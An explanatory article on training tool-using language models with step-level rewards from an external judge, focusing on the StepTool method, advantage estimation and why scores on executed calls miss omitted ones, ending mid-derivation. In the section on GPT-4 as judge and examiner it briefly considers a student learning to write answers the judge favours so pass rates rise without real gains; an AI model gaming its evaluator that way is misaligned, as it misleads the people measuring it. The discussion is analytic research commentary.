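# Step-level rewards from external judges in tool-use training, and why they miss omitted calls

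## Tool calls, rewards and judges: the background

Step-level reward from an external judge is a method for training language models to use tools such as search engines, calculators and databases. The model in training, the student, works through practice tasks. A second model, the judge, is usually stronger; it reads what the student did and scores each tool call. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the student so that calls with high scores become more likely. *StepTool* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known system of this kind, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge.

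*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes three successive approaches to tool use. Developers first relied on prompting alone, using models that were already trained. They then fine-tuned models on recorded examples, which teaches a model to imitate calls somebody else made. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, came third. It lets a model try calls that no example contains and learn from the results. Researchers have used it to work on when a model should call a tool and when it should rely on what it already knows, a question that imitation handles poorly.

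### How a model calls a tool

A language model produces only text. The developer gives it a list of the available tools and the inputs each one accepts. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, the model never runs anything itself. It writes a structured request, a program outside the model carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation.

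OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, shows the whole exchange with a weather example. A developer offers the model a tool named get_weather, which takes a location. A user asks about the weather in Paris. The model writes a call containing the tool's name and the argument "Paris", in a format that a program can read. The developer's application looks up the weather, gets back 25 degrees Celsius, and sends the model everything so far, including the call and its result. The model then replies to the user or, if it needs more information, writes another call, and the process repeats. By default, the number of calls is up to the model and can be zero.

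One complete attempt at a task, from the question to the final answer, is a rollout. A rollout consists of steps. A step is one decision of the student: a tool call, or a stretch of reasoning or an answer without a call. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, treat a rollout with T calls as an alternation between the student's writing and the tools' output:

$$\text{question} \to a_1 \to o_1 \to \dots \to a_T \to o_T \to \text{final answer}$$

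The student writes each a and the final answer, and each o is the tool's output in response to an a. Training has to skip the tool outputs, because otherwise the student would also learn to generate them. *CriticSearch* (2025), a training method for search agents, applies its updates only to the reasoning, the search queries and the final answer, and masks out the text that the search engine returned.

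Typical tool-using rollouts last from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on how to distribute rewards within rollouts. Rollouts in one software engineering set-up that Zhang cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

### Policy, return and advantage

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the student seen as a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every state, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where θ denotes the student's adjustable weights. The state s is everything in the student's context at that moment: the question, the earlier calls and their results. A reward is a number that the training program attaches to something the student did. The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the rollout. Many algorithms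 shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ before summing them.

The advantage of a step is how much higher the expected return is after the step than before it. A high return alone doesn't show that a step was good, because on an easy question the student will probably succeed even after a clumsy step. Suppose a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the student answers correctly 60% of the time from some state. The value of that state is 0.6. If a tool call raises the chance of success to 80%, its advantage is 0.2. If it lowers the chance to 50%, its advantage is −0.1, even though half of those rollouts still succeed.

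Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the standard formula for turning advantages into changes to the policy:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} A_k \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

Here g is the update to the weights. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the direction that moves the weights to make action $a_k$ more probable in state $s_k$. The estimated advantage $A_k$ multiplies this term. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and zero leaves them unchanged. The update g averages these products over the N steps in a batch of rollouts. A tool call contains many tokens, so in practice the algorithm applies the advantage to every token of the call.

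The true advantage is unknown, and algorithms differ in how they estimate it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, usually uses a learned value function, a network that predicts the return from a given state. This prediction is the baseline against which the actual return is compared. PPO also limits how far one update can go. It computes the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and with a typical setting there is nothing to gain from moving this ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit of any kind.

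For a language model, the value function is expensive. It is often another copy of a very large network, and Zhang describes how hard it is to get reliable predictions from it over thousands of tokens. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without it, which saves the memory for the extra copy, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The student attempts the same question several times, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the value function. In the usual version, rollout i gets the advantage

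$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where R is the reward of a rollout and std the standard deviation within the group. If two of four rollouts are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct rollouts get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one of the four is correct, it gets about +1.7 and the other three about −0.6 each, so a rare success counts for more. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the student nothing. For that reason the training set-up in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects samples with nonzero advantage in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full.

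### Outcome reward and the credit problem

The simplest reward is an outcome reward, a single number for the final answer. It can work very well. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model with GRPO and rules that checked whether the answer was correct and the output followed the required format. They put no constraints on the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model had no tools and wrote each solution in one go.

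A question such as "How many degrees Fahrenheit warmer is Paris than Oslo today?" requires several calls. The student looks up Paris (25 °C) and Oslo (15 °C), calculates the difference, and passes the resulting 10 to a tool that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The tool returns 50, because 10 °C is 50 °F, and the student answers "50 degrees". The correct answer is 18, because a difference of one degree Celsius equals 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit, and the 32 added when converting a temperature does not apply to a difference.

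If this failed rollout is one of four, and two of the four are correct, GRPO with an outcome reward gives it an advantage of −1 and applies that same −1 to every step in it.

| Step | What the student did | Result | Did it help? | Advantage from outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Called the weather tool for Paris | 25 °C | Yes | −1 |
| 2 | Called the weather tool for Oslo | 15 °C | Yes | −1 |
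| 3 | Called the conversion tool on the difference | 50 °F | No | −1 |
| 4 | Answered "50 degrees" | Wrong | No | −1 |

Steps 1 and 2 were correct, but training on this rollout makes both less likely. Tao and colleagues describe the same problem in search agents, where a failed rollout may begin with searches that brought the student closer to the answer. They also point out that a successful rollout may include pointless searches, which the outcome reward encourages along with the other steps.

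Outcome rewards can still teach the right thing, because errors in credit average out over enough rollouts. If the two correct rollouts also began by looking up Paris and Oslo, the weather calls received +1 there, and the pushes on those calls roughly cancel over the group of four. The conversion call appears only in failures, so its probability drops, as it should. Long tasks can need many more rollouts, though. Two attempts at a short question often share their first steps, but two attempts at a task with 60 calls soon diverge, which leaves little to cancel. Zhang's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that at 100 turns, the signal-to-noise ratio for a single action is roughly 100 times worse than in single-turn reasoning. The credit problem makes learning slow and noisy, especially in long rollouts, but outcome rewards have trained some multi-step tool users successfully. Hu and colleagues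 cite Search-R1, which learned to reformulate its search queries from outcome rewards alone.

A step reward is a number attached to a single step. In the example, a sensible scheme would give steps 1 and 2 a positive number and step 3 a negative number or zero. The algorithm adds these numbers into the returns and computes an advantage for each step separately, so the two weather calls no longer have to get the same advantage as the conversion. Most systems keep the outcome reward as well. Someone or something must still supply the step rewards.

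### Why the judge is usually a stronger model

Having people score every call would be slow and costly. A modest training batch of 100 questions, with eight rollouts per question and ten calls per rollout, contains 8,000 calls, and the next batch contains 8,000 new ones because the student has changed.

Rules take little compute and reliably catch some errors. A short program can check that the tool exists, that the student filled in all the required arguments and that the call ran without an error message. The conversion call in the example passes all these checks, and its output is correct, since 10 °C is 50 °F. But the call doesn't help answer the question, and recognizing that requires understanding the question.

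An external judge is a separate language model that scores the student model's steps during training and is not used afterwards. Developers usually choose a judge stronger than the student because it has to detect the student's mistakes. A judge that itself confuses temperatures with temperature differences, for example, would probably approve a conversion that makes the same mistake. A strong general model also needs no extra training to act as a judge, only a prompt that describes the scoring scale.

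Some researchers replace the external judge with a process reward model, a dedicated model trained to score steps, but it needs labelled steps to learn from. Tao and colleagues instead take a frozen copy of the student from before training and measure how much each tool result raises the probability that this copy assigns to the correct answer. This method requires a known correct answer for every training question, and it measures only progress towards that answer.

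A judge's score is also an opinion about a step, even if a well-informed one. Measuring what a call contributed would require repeatedly restoring the situation just before it, letting the student do something else, and comparing how the rollouts end. Zhang therefore classifies judges' scores as proxies until someone has checked them against such reruns.

### Four cases of a call decision

The examples so far have been about good and bad calls. But the student first has to decide whether to call a tool at all, and here it matters whether it needs one. Sometimes the answer is obvious. Anthropic's documentation lists current prices and today's weather among the things that require a tool, and translation and general-knowledge questions among those that do not. Between these extremes, the answer depends on the model. A large model may multiply two four-digit numbers correctly every time, while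 a small one needs a calculator.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a particular model needs a tool to answer a question. The model answers the question ten times without tools, and it counts as needing the tool if any answer is wrong. The standard is strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing help, but it captures student-relative need, meaning whether this student, rather than models in general, fails without the tool.

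Cheng and colleagues then gave the models access to the tools and sorted each decision into one of four cases.

| Did the student need the call? | Did it make the call? | Example | Assessment | Is there an executed call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Looks up today's weather in Paris | Correct | Yes |
| Yes | No | States today's weather in Paris without looking it up | Omitted call | No |
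| No | Yes | Uses a calculator for 7 + 5 | Unnecessary call | Yes |
| No | No | Answers 12 directly | Correct | No |

They applied the scheme to whole questions. In a longer rollout, the same four cases arise at every step, and whether a call is necessary can change between steps. For example, a model that needs the weather in Paris has to look it up once, but doesn't need to repeat the same call a moment later.

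An executed call is one that the student made and the environment ran. Only two of the four cases produce one, and a judge that scores executed calls can, at least in principle, distinguish them by whether the call was useful. In the other two cases, the student wrote ordinary text instead of making a call. That was a mistake in one case and correct in the other, but a list of executed calls has no entry for either.

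## How StepTool scores and trains each step

Yu and colleagues designed StepTool to address two limits of fine-tuning on recorded examples. A model that imitates fixed sequences of calls adapts poorly to new tasks, and the expert who produced the examples may have solved the tasks inefficiently. StepTool instead lets the model attempt tasks on its own, has GPT-4 score every call, and trains the model on those scores with PPO. The paper first appeared in 2024, and the final version appeared in 2025 at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management.

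### What the judge reads and scores

The three students could already call tools before this training began. One was ToolLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had fine-tuned on recorded tool use. Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the other two, the general-purpose models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, on solutions recorded from GPT-4. Each student then attempted tasks from a set of 5,000 in ToolBench, which is built around thousands of real web services. These attempts contain the student's own mistakes, which recordings of GPT-4 would mostly lack.

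StepTool has only two kinds of step, tool calls and the final answer. Any reasoning the student writes before a call belongs to that call's step. A rollout with T steps therefore consists of T − 1 calls followed by an answer.

A combination of simple rules and GPT-4 scores these steps. Rules can establish much of whether a call worked, but whether it was useful is a matter for GPT-4. Its prompt contains the user's query, all the intermediate steps and the final answer, and it asks for three judgements:

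- for each intermediate step, whether the student called a tool successfully (0 or 1)
- for each intermediate step, how much it contributed to the final answer (0 to 5)
- for the final answer, whether the task is solved, unsolved or unsure.

GPT-4 returns these judgements in a structured format with one field for each. Each request covers a whole rollout, so GPT-4 has the outcome in its context when it scores the first call. This helps because a search that returns nothing relevant may look reasonable at the time, but the rest of the rollout shows that the student never used the result.

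But the prompt doesn't include a correct answer, so GPT-4 has to judge whether the task is solved without one. The prompt also doesn't list the tools available to the student, and it has no field for a call the student should have made. If the student skips a necessary search, GPT-4 can reflect that only in its verdict on the final answer.

The wording of the contribution score is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a call's contribution to solving the task or to the answer the student actually gave. In the Paris and Oslo example, the student wrongly put a temperature difference through the conversion tool and answered "50 degrees" instead of 18. The conversion call contributed nothing to solving the task, but the student's answer came straight from it. Yu and colleagues evidently mean contribution to solving the task, since they describe the score as a measure of how far a call helps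 to do that, with low scores for redundant steps and irrelevant outputs. A judge that takes the prompt literally could still give the conversion a 5.

### One round of scoring

StepTool scores the calls only once, which avoids the expense of judging new ones throughout training. *Codes for StepTool*, the guide in the team's code repository, describes two stages. In the first, GPT-4 and the rules score the calls, and the results go into a data file. In the second, PPO trains the student on that file. The example command makes five passes through the file.

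All the calls in the file come from the student as it was at the start of training, so it never gets feedback on calls it learns to make later. The method would also allow repeated rounds, for example with a reward model trained on GPT-4's scores. Yu and colleagues say they stopped after one round because of time and cost, and they think further rounds might have improved the results.

A file of finished rollouts is also limited because it contains only the call that the student made at each point. It shows how a different call would have turned out only if the student happened to try it in another rollout. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this limitation for recorded tool use in general in *Choosing Before Acting*.

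### The reward formula

Yu and colleagues turn the scores into one reward per step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \alpha \cdot \mathrm{SuccCalling}(a_t, s_{t+1}) + \mathrm{Contribution}(a_t, a_T) & \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T-1 \\ \mathrm{IsSolved}(q, a_T) & \text{for } t = T \end{cases}$$

The first line applies to tool calls. SuccCalling is 1 if the call works and 0 if it doesn't, and it depends on the call $a_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$, which includes the tool's response. Contribution is the rating from 0 to 5 of how much the call helped. The factor α sets the weight of SuccCalling relative to Contribution. The second line applies to the final answer $a_T$, whose reward depends only on whether it resolves the query q.

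Without some adjustment, the contribution ratings would far outweigh the other rewards. Two calls rated 5 add 10 points, while solving the task adds only one. Yu and colleagues write that they normalise the rewards for calls and for final answers to a uniform scale, but they don't give the formula, and *Codes for StepTool* doesn't contain one either.

This leaves open whether any step reward is negative. GPT-4's scores for calls start at zero, so dividing them by their maximum would leave none negative, while subtracting an average would push the weaker calls below zero. The choice matters because PPO adds up the rewards in a rollout. If no reward is negative, an additional call can't reduce the total, except by slightly delaying later rewards.

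Suppose a working call is worth 0.2, a top contribution rating adds 0.8, and a correct final answer is worth 1. GPT-4 gives both weather calls the top rating and the conversion call a contribution of 0. Each weather call then gets a reward of 1. The conversion call gets 0.2 because it ran without an error, even though it made the final answer wrong, and the final answer gets 0.

### From step rewards to advantages

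A reward of 0.2 doesn't tell the algorithm whether to make the conversion call more or less likely. That depends on the advantage, which Yu and colleagues define as the discounted return from a step onwards minus the return that the value function predicted:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k \; - \; V(s_t)$$

The example configuration in *Codes for StepTool* sets the discount factor γ to 0.99. In a rollout with two calls and an answer, the first call receives its own reward, 99% of the second call's reward and 98% of the final answer's reward. Whether training makes a call more likely therefore depends only partly on GPT-4's score for that call.

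Suppose the student solves the Paris and Oslo question half of the time. In the successful rollouts, it looks up both temperatures and answers "18 degrees" directly. In the failed ones, it adds the conversion call. Ignoring the small discount, a successful rollout has a return of 3 (1 + 1 + 1) and a failed one has a return of 2.2 (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0). An accurate value function predicts the average, 2.6, at the start. The failed rollout then looks like this:

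| Step in the failed rollout | Step reward | Return from this step | Predicted return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather call for Paris | 1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Weather call for Oslo | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Conversion call | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Answer "50 degrees" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conversion gets a negative advantage although its reward is positive, because the student does better on average from that state. Both weather calls also get −0.4, despite their perfect scores, because their returns include later rewards, which were lower than usual. Over many rollouts this averages out, since the same weather calls get +0.4 whenever the student succeeds, but in a single rollout a sum of step rewards doesn't isolate the mistake.

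The value function can do better. Yu and colleagues use a standard refinement called generalised advantage estimation, which starts from the surprise at each step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the reward for the step plus the change in the predicted return. For the Paris call it is 1 + 1.6 − 2.6 = 0, and for the Oslo call 1 + 0.6 − 1.6 = 0. Both calls went as expected. For the conversion it is 0.2 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the whole loss appears at the step that caused it. The advantage of a step is its own surprise plus the later ones, with each further step shrinking them by a factor γλ:

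$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Setting λ = 0 gives only the conversion a negative advantage, while λ = 1 reproduces the numbers in the table. A common setting is 0.95, which would still give the Paris call an advantage of about −0.36. Developers usually choose a high λ because the value function is never as accurate as in this example, and a low λ would make the student depend on the value function's errors.

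A perfect value function would locate the conversion error with an outcome reward alone. It would predict a 50% chance of success until the student made the conversion call and 0% afterwards. The step rewards matter because a real value function has to learn these predictions from a limited number of rollouts. A low score right after the call is easier to learn from than a failure at the end, which could have many causes.

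The rest of the training follows ordinary PPO, with an added penalty when the student's token probabilities drift too far from their earlier values. The example configuration uses LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights instead of adjusting all of the student's weights. Everything ran on four Nvidia A100 chips. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that PPO training can be unstable.

### Test results

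Yu and colleagues tested the students on two benchmarks, StableToolBench and ToolLens. StableToolBench is a more stable version of ToolBench with 765 solvable tasks. The 474 tasks in group I1 require a single tool, which may offer several functions. The 230 tasks in group I2 require several tools from one category, and the 61 tasks in group I3 combine tools from different categories. Two or three calls are enough for 88.5% of the tasks, so the results provide little evidence about long rollouts, where the credit problem is worst.

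The pass rate is the share of tasks that GPT-4 judged the student to have solved. Each task comes with a list of relevant tools, and tool recall is the share of those tools that the student called. The list is the same for every student, so recall doesn't measure which tools a particular student needed. A student that already knew part of the answer and skipped the call for it would have lower recall.

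The comparison includes five other ways of training the same student. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitates recorded solutions and is the starting point for StepTool. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains the student on its own successful rollouts. PPO with a final reward uses only the verdict on the answer. ETO learns from pairs of better and worse rollouts, and ArCHer is a reinforcement learning method with a value function for whole turns. The following results are for ToolLLaMA with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the student reasons and makes calls in one continuous sequence. Each cell shows the pass rate in per cent, followed by recall.

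| Training method | I1 | I2 | I3 | ToolLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.6 / 0.80 | 47.1 / 0.81 | 40.4 / 0.68 | 40.2 / 0.68 |
| RFT | 50.2 / 0.81 | 45.9 / 0.82 | 38.5 / 0.75 | 39.5 / 0.73 |
| PPO, final reward | 50.9 / 0.80 | 46.6 / 0.82 | 40.2 / 0.69 | 39.2 / 0.68 |
| ETO | 50.3 / 0.79 | 45.9 / 0.79 | 38.8 / 0.72 | 40.2 / 0.72 |
| ArCHer | 51.8 / 0.80 | 47.5 / 0.80 | 35.5 / 0.69 | 42.8 / 0.67 |
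| StepTool | 61.1 / 0.87 | 56.6 / 0.90 | 45.9 / 0.77 | 47.3 / 0.75 |

StepTool had the highest pass rate and recall on all four test sets. On I1 it solved 61.1% of the tasks, against 51.8% for ArCHer, the best alternative. Its recall there was 0.874, compared with 0.795 after supervised fine-tuning. The other reinforcement learning methods barely improved on their starting point, and PPO with a final reward gained 0.3 points on I1.

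Higher recall doesn't always bring a higher pass rate. On I3, RFT raised recall from 0.68 to 0.75, but the pass rate fell by about 2 points. ToolLens shows the same pattern with smaller changes. Calling more of the right tools doesn't help much if the student passes them the wrong arguments or misuses the results.

Yu and colleagues also tested a search strategy that lets the student abandon an unpromising path and try another. With this strategy, StepTool's lead over the best alternative on I1 shrinks from 9.3 points to 4.1 (64.1% against 60.0%). One plausible reason is that a student that can back up has less need to choose the right call the first time.

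The team ran each model once and had GPT-4 evaluate the results three times. The reported margins of error, mostly one or two points, therefore reflect GPT-4's consistency and exclude variation from training runs and task selection. For the 474 tasks of I1, task selection alone gives each pass rate a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead there is hard to attribute to chance. For the 61 tasks of I3, the standard error is about 6 points, which is more than StepTool's gain over supervised fine-tuning there.

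The size of the effect also differs between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, ToolLLaMA solved about 54% of the I1 tasks before StepTool and about 58% afterwards, a gain of 4 points, compared with 10 in the later results. *Codes for StepTool* notes only that the team re-evaluated all results in May 2025 to make sure GPT-4's verdicts were stable.

That earlier version gives pass rates for all three students, averaged over six subsets of StableToolBench. The first number in each cell is for chain-of-thought prompting and the second for the search strategy.

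| Student | Fine-tuning only | PPO, final reward | StepTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 49.3 / 53.8 | 45.3 / 51.2 | 53.5 / 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 / 55.0 | 50.1 / 55.1 | 51.7 / 57.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 51.3 / 58.6 | 53.1 / 59.0 | 54.2 / 62.0 |

StepTool comes first in all six comparisons, with gains of 2.7 to 4.2 points over fine-tuning alone. For Qwen2 with chain-of-thought prompting, it leads PPO with a final reward by only 1.1 points. The averages weight every subset equally, and the 61 tasks of I3 account for more than half of ToolLLaMA's gain with the search strategy. The gain is consistent across student models, but a few points is a safer estimate of its size than ten.

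### GPT-4 as judge and examiner

The same version of GPT-4 that scored the calls for training also decided which test tasks the students had solved. If GPT-4 too readily accepts confident, well-organised answers, for example, training on its scores would teach the student to write such answers, and the pass rate would rise without the student solving more tasks. The test server also uses a GPT-4 model to imitate a tool when it has no stored response to replay.

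Two results suggest that StepTool's gains are at least partly real. First, PPO with a final reward trained on the same GPT-4 verdicts about solved tasks, but it gained almost nothing. If the student could raise its pass rate simply by learning what kinds of answers GPT-4 tends to accept, this method should have benefited too. Second, recall also went up, and recall compares the student's calls with a fixed list, so it doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgment of the answer. The pass rates could still be somewhat inflated. Human graders, or a different judge for the test, would have given a cleaner result.

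Yu and colleagues note that errors in the scores could mislead the student. For future systems, they suggest averaging several reward models, collecting scores from more than one source, and revising the scoring based on results. StepTool itself relied on GPT-4 and the rules.

### Removing parts of the method

Yu and colleagues removed parts of StepTool one at a time to see which ones matter. The results, from the earlier version of the paper, are average pass rates for ToolLLaMA with chain-of-thought prompting.

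| Variant | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA before StepTool | 49.3% |
| Full StepTool | 53.5% |
| Without step rewards | 48.1% |
| Without multi-step optimisation | 46.9% |

In the variant without step rewards, every tool call gets a reward of 0 and only the final answer counts. The pass rate drops by 5.4 points, to slightly below the student's rate before training. This is the most direct evidence that scoring individual calls helps, because the algorithm is otherwise the same.

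The variant without multi-step optimisation keeps the scores but splits each rollout into partial rollouts that end with an intermediate call, which PPO treats as separate examples. Each call then presumably gets credit only for its own score, not for what it makes possible later. This change hurt performance most, leaving the student 2.4 points worse than before training. GPT-4's scores helped only when combined with a return that links each call to the rest of the rollout, including the final answer.

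Both results are averages over subsets with very different outcomes. Without step rewards, for example, the student improved from 54.2% to 57.2% on one subset of I1 and fell from 56.5% to 45.1% on another. Each variant had only one training run, so we can't tell how much of this is noise.

### New solutions or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning can make a student more likely to find solutions it already finds occasionally, or it can lead the student to solutions it would never have found. Yu and colleagues tried to distinguish these two effects with pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training only made existing solutions more frequent, the untrained student should catch up given enough attempts.

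They selected 20 tasks from each of the six subsets and had ToolLLaMA attempt each task eight times, before and after StepTool.

| Attempts per task | Before StepTool | After StepTool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.3% | 60.7% |
| 4 | 62.2% | 69.9% |
| 8 | 67.6% | 73.5% |

The trained student stays ahead of the untrained one, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it has discovered something new. Eight attempts are too few to support this. If the untrained student finds a solution 5% of the time, that solution has only about a one in three chance of appearing in eight attempts. Training could make it frequent, and it would then look new. The gap also shrinks from 7.7 points at four attempts to 5.9 at eight, where the untrained student is slightly ahead on two of the six subsets. The data fit a student that has become more reliable at things it could already sometimes do.

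### Missing calls became rarer

After training, StepTool's students called more of the relevant tools but didn't make more calls overall. In the earlier version of the paper, ToolLLaMA averaged 2.39 calls per task before training and 2.37 after, and the differences for the other students were similarly small. Yu and colleagues caution that the number of calls is hard to interpret, because a low number can mean that the student missed something important and a high number can mean that it made unnecessary calls. Together with the higher recall, the nearly constant number suggests that the students mostly replaced useless calls with useful ones.

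Recall can rise because the student picks the right tool where it used to pick a wrong one, or because it makes a call where it used to stop too early. Yu and colleagues give a case study of each. In the first, a user planning a film night asks for information about a channel, the comments on one video, and a site where they can stream or download another. ToolLLaMA gets the channel information and the comments. For the last request, it calls the comment tool again and answers with more comments instead of a link. After StepTool, the student calls the download tool at this point and finds the link. Before StepTool, the student both made a wrong call and omitted the right one, and an external judge can give the wrong call a low score.

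In the second case, the user wants cocktail recipes with vodka and a recipe from a database of birthday cakes. ToolLLaMA retrieves the cocktails but finishes without calling the tool for the detailed cake recipe. This is strictly an omitted call, because there is no wrong call in its place for a judge to mark down. After StepTool training, the student makes the call and solves the task. This is a single example that Yu and colleagues selected, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But recall rose on all four test sets, even though GPT-4 had scored only the calls that the students made.

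## Why a score on executed calls cannot register an omitted one

A judge that scores only executed calls cannot directly penalise an omitted one. But an omission can still lower the student's advantage, because the student also learns from the final answer and the training algorithm compares each rollout with other rollouts or with a prediction. This may explain StepTool's higher recall.

### What the judge adds to the reward

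Let $E(\tau)$ be the set of steps in a rollout τ at which the student made an executed call. Let $j_t$ be the judge's score for the call at step t, and $R(\tau)$ the outcome reward. Without discounting, the total reward is

$$G(\tau) = R(\tau) + \sum_{t \in E(\tau)} j_t$$

An omitted call isn't in $E(\tau)$, so it adds no term to the sum. In a rollout without any calls, the sum is zero whether or not the student needed a tool, so no choice of scores can separate these two cases. A more capable judge would score the executed calls more accurately, but a step without a call would still have no score.

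A judge that reads the whole rollout, as GPT-4 does in StepTool, may well detect a missing call. Suppose the student looks up the temperature in Paris, guesses the one in Oslo and gets the difference wrong. GPT-4 might give the Paris call a 2 instead of a 5 because it contributed little without the second lookup. The omission then lowers the sum of the scores, but the low score goes to the Paris call, which was correct, so training would discourage one needed call because another was missing.

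The judge's part of the reward therefore contains no penalty for the omission itself. Training with such a judge can still discourage omissions, because the outcome reward covers the whole rollout, including the consequences of what the student left out, and the advantage depends on more than the rollout's own reward.

### Four attempts at the same question

Suppose a question needs two calls, A and B, and the student attempts it four times. In the first rollout it makes both calls and answers correctly. In the second it makes only call A and gets the answer wrong. In the third it makes no call and guesses correctly. In the fourth it makes both calls and an unnecessary call C, and answers correctly. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

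The table compares an outcome reward alone with three ways of adding a judge's scores. The numbers are illustrative, not experimental results. Each cell shows the total reward, with the advantage GRPO would compute from it in brackets.

| Rollout | Outcome only | Judge deducts 0.5 per unnecessary call | Judge adds 0.5 per useful call, 0.1 per unnecessary one | Same scores, averaged over the calls |
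|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, right | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.90) | 2.0 (+0.89) | 1.5 (+1.05) |
| A only, wrong | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.51) | 0.5 (−1.33) | 0.5 (−1.53) |
| No call, right by luck | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+0.90) | 1.0 (−0.59) | 1.0 (−0.24) |
| A, B and C, right | 1 (+0.58) | 0.5 (−0.30) | 2.1 (+1.04) | 1.37 (+0.71) |

If the judge only deducts, the sum of the scores can never rise above zero, and a student can always reach zero by making no calls. A lucky guess therefore ties with a careful rollout for the highest advantage in the group, and a student that gathered everything but made one unnecessary call does worse than the one that guessed.

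In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with exactly this reward. They had found that students learned to search the web whenever a prompt contained a certain cue, such as a tag that had accompanied the factual questions in training. To stop this, they had a judge deduct 0.5 for every call it considered unnecessary. Useful calls earned no bonus, so that the student had no reason to make calls for their own sake. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the penalty cut the search rate with one cue present from 40.1% to 0.2%. But Yang and colleagues report results with the penalty only for mathematics problems, where not searching is the right decision. Half of the training questions were factual and benefited from search, so the outcome reward probably protected some of the useful searches, but it is unknown how many the student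 gave up.

Adding 0.5 for each useful call puts the careful rollout well ahead of the guess, which misses the 1.0 that calls A and B would have earned. But the unnecessary call C also earns something, so the rollout that includes it scores highest. Nor does the missed bonus specifically penalize omission, because a student that already knows the answer, and so omits nothing by skipping A and B, gets the same score as the guess.

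Averaging the scores removes the reward for additional weak calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which presents a training method for multi-step tool use, averages a score for whether each call is valid. In the example, averaging drops the fourth rollout to 1.37, and the careful one leads with 1.5. But a student that makes only call A and then guesses correctly also gets 1.5, so the average doesn't reflect that B is missing. A needed call can even lower the average. If the judge gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.4, making call B lowers it from 0.5 to 0.45.

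Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, avoid dividing by the number of searches because that would reward a student for stopping after one lucky retrieval. The method in *Synthesize and Reward* needs a separate term, based on a list of reference calls, to detect omitted calls.

A single group of four exaggerates the importance of luck, which averages out over many rollouts. If guesses are right 30% of the time and careful rollouts 90% of the time, guessing has the lower expected reward under all four schemes. Lucky guesses become a problem when guesses are often right, or when the student uses its tools so badly that calling them hardly improves its answers.

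### How an omission can still lower the advantage

The simplest indirect penalty for an omitted call comes from a wrong final answer. In the second rollout, the student omitted call B, failed, and got a strongly negative advantage under every scheme, because other rollouts in the group made the call and succeeded.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, a study of how recorded examples affect tool use in later reinforcement learning, derive how strong this pressure is. They consider a single question and an outcome reward without a judge. Let I be the share of rollouts that use a tool at least once, C the success rate of those rollouts, and D the success rate of the rollouts without a tool. In their idealised model of training, the probability of each rollout changes in proportion to the difference between its reward and the average reward. The share of tool-using rollouts then changes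 at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(1 - I)\,(C - D)$$

Tool use grows only if rollouts with tools succeed more often than rollouts without them. If the success rates are 90% with tools and 30% without, the student will use tools more and more, even though no part of the reward scores omitted calls. This refutes the broader claim. This simplified model leaves out real GRPO's update limits and sampling noise, but they don't change the direction of the effect.

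The same derivation works with a judge. Let J be the average sum of the judge's scores in tool-using rollouts. In rollouts without a call this sum is always zero, so the rate becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I\,(1 - I)\,(C + J - D)$$

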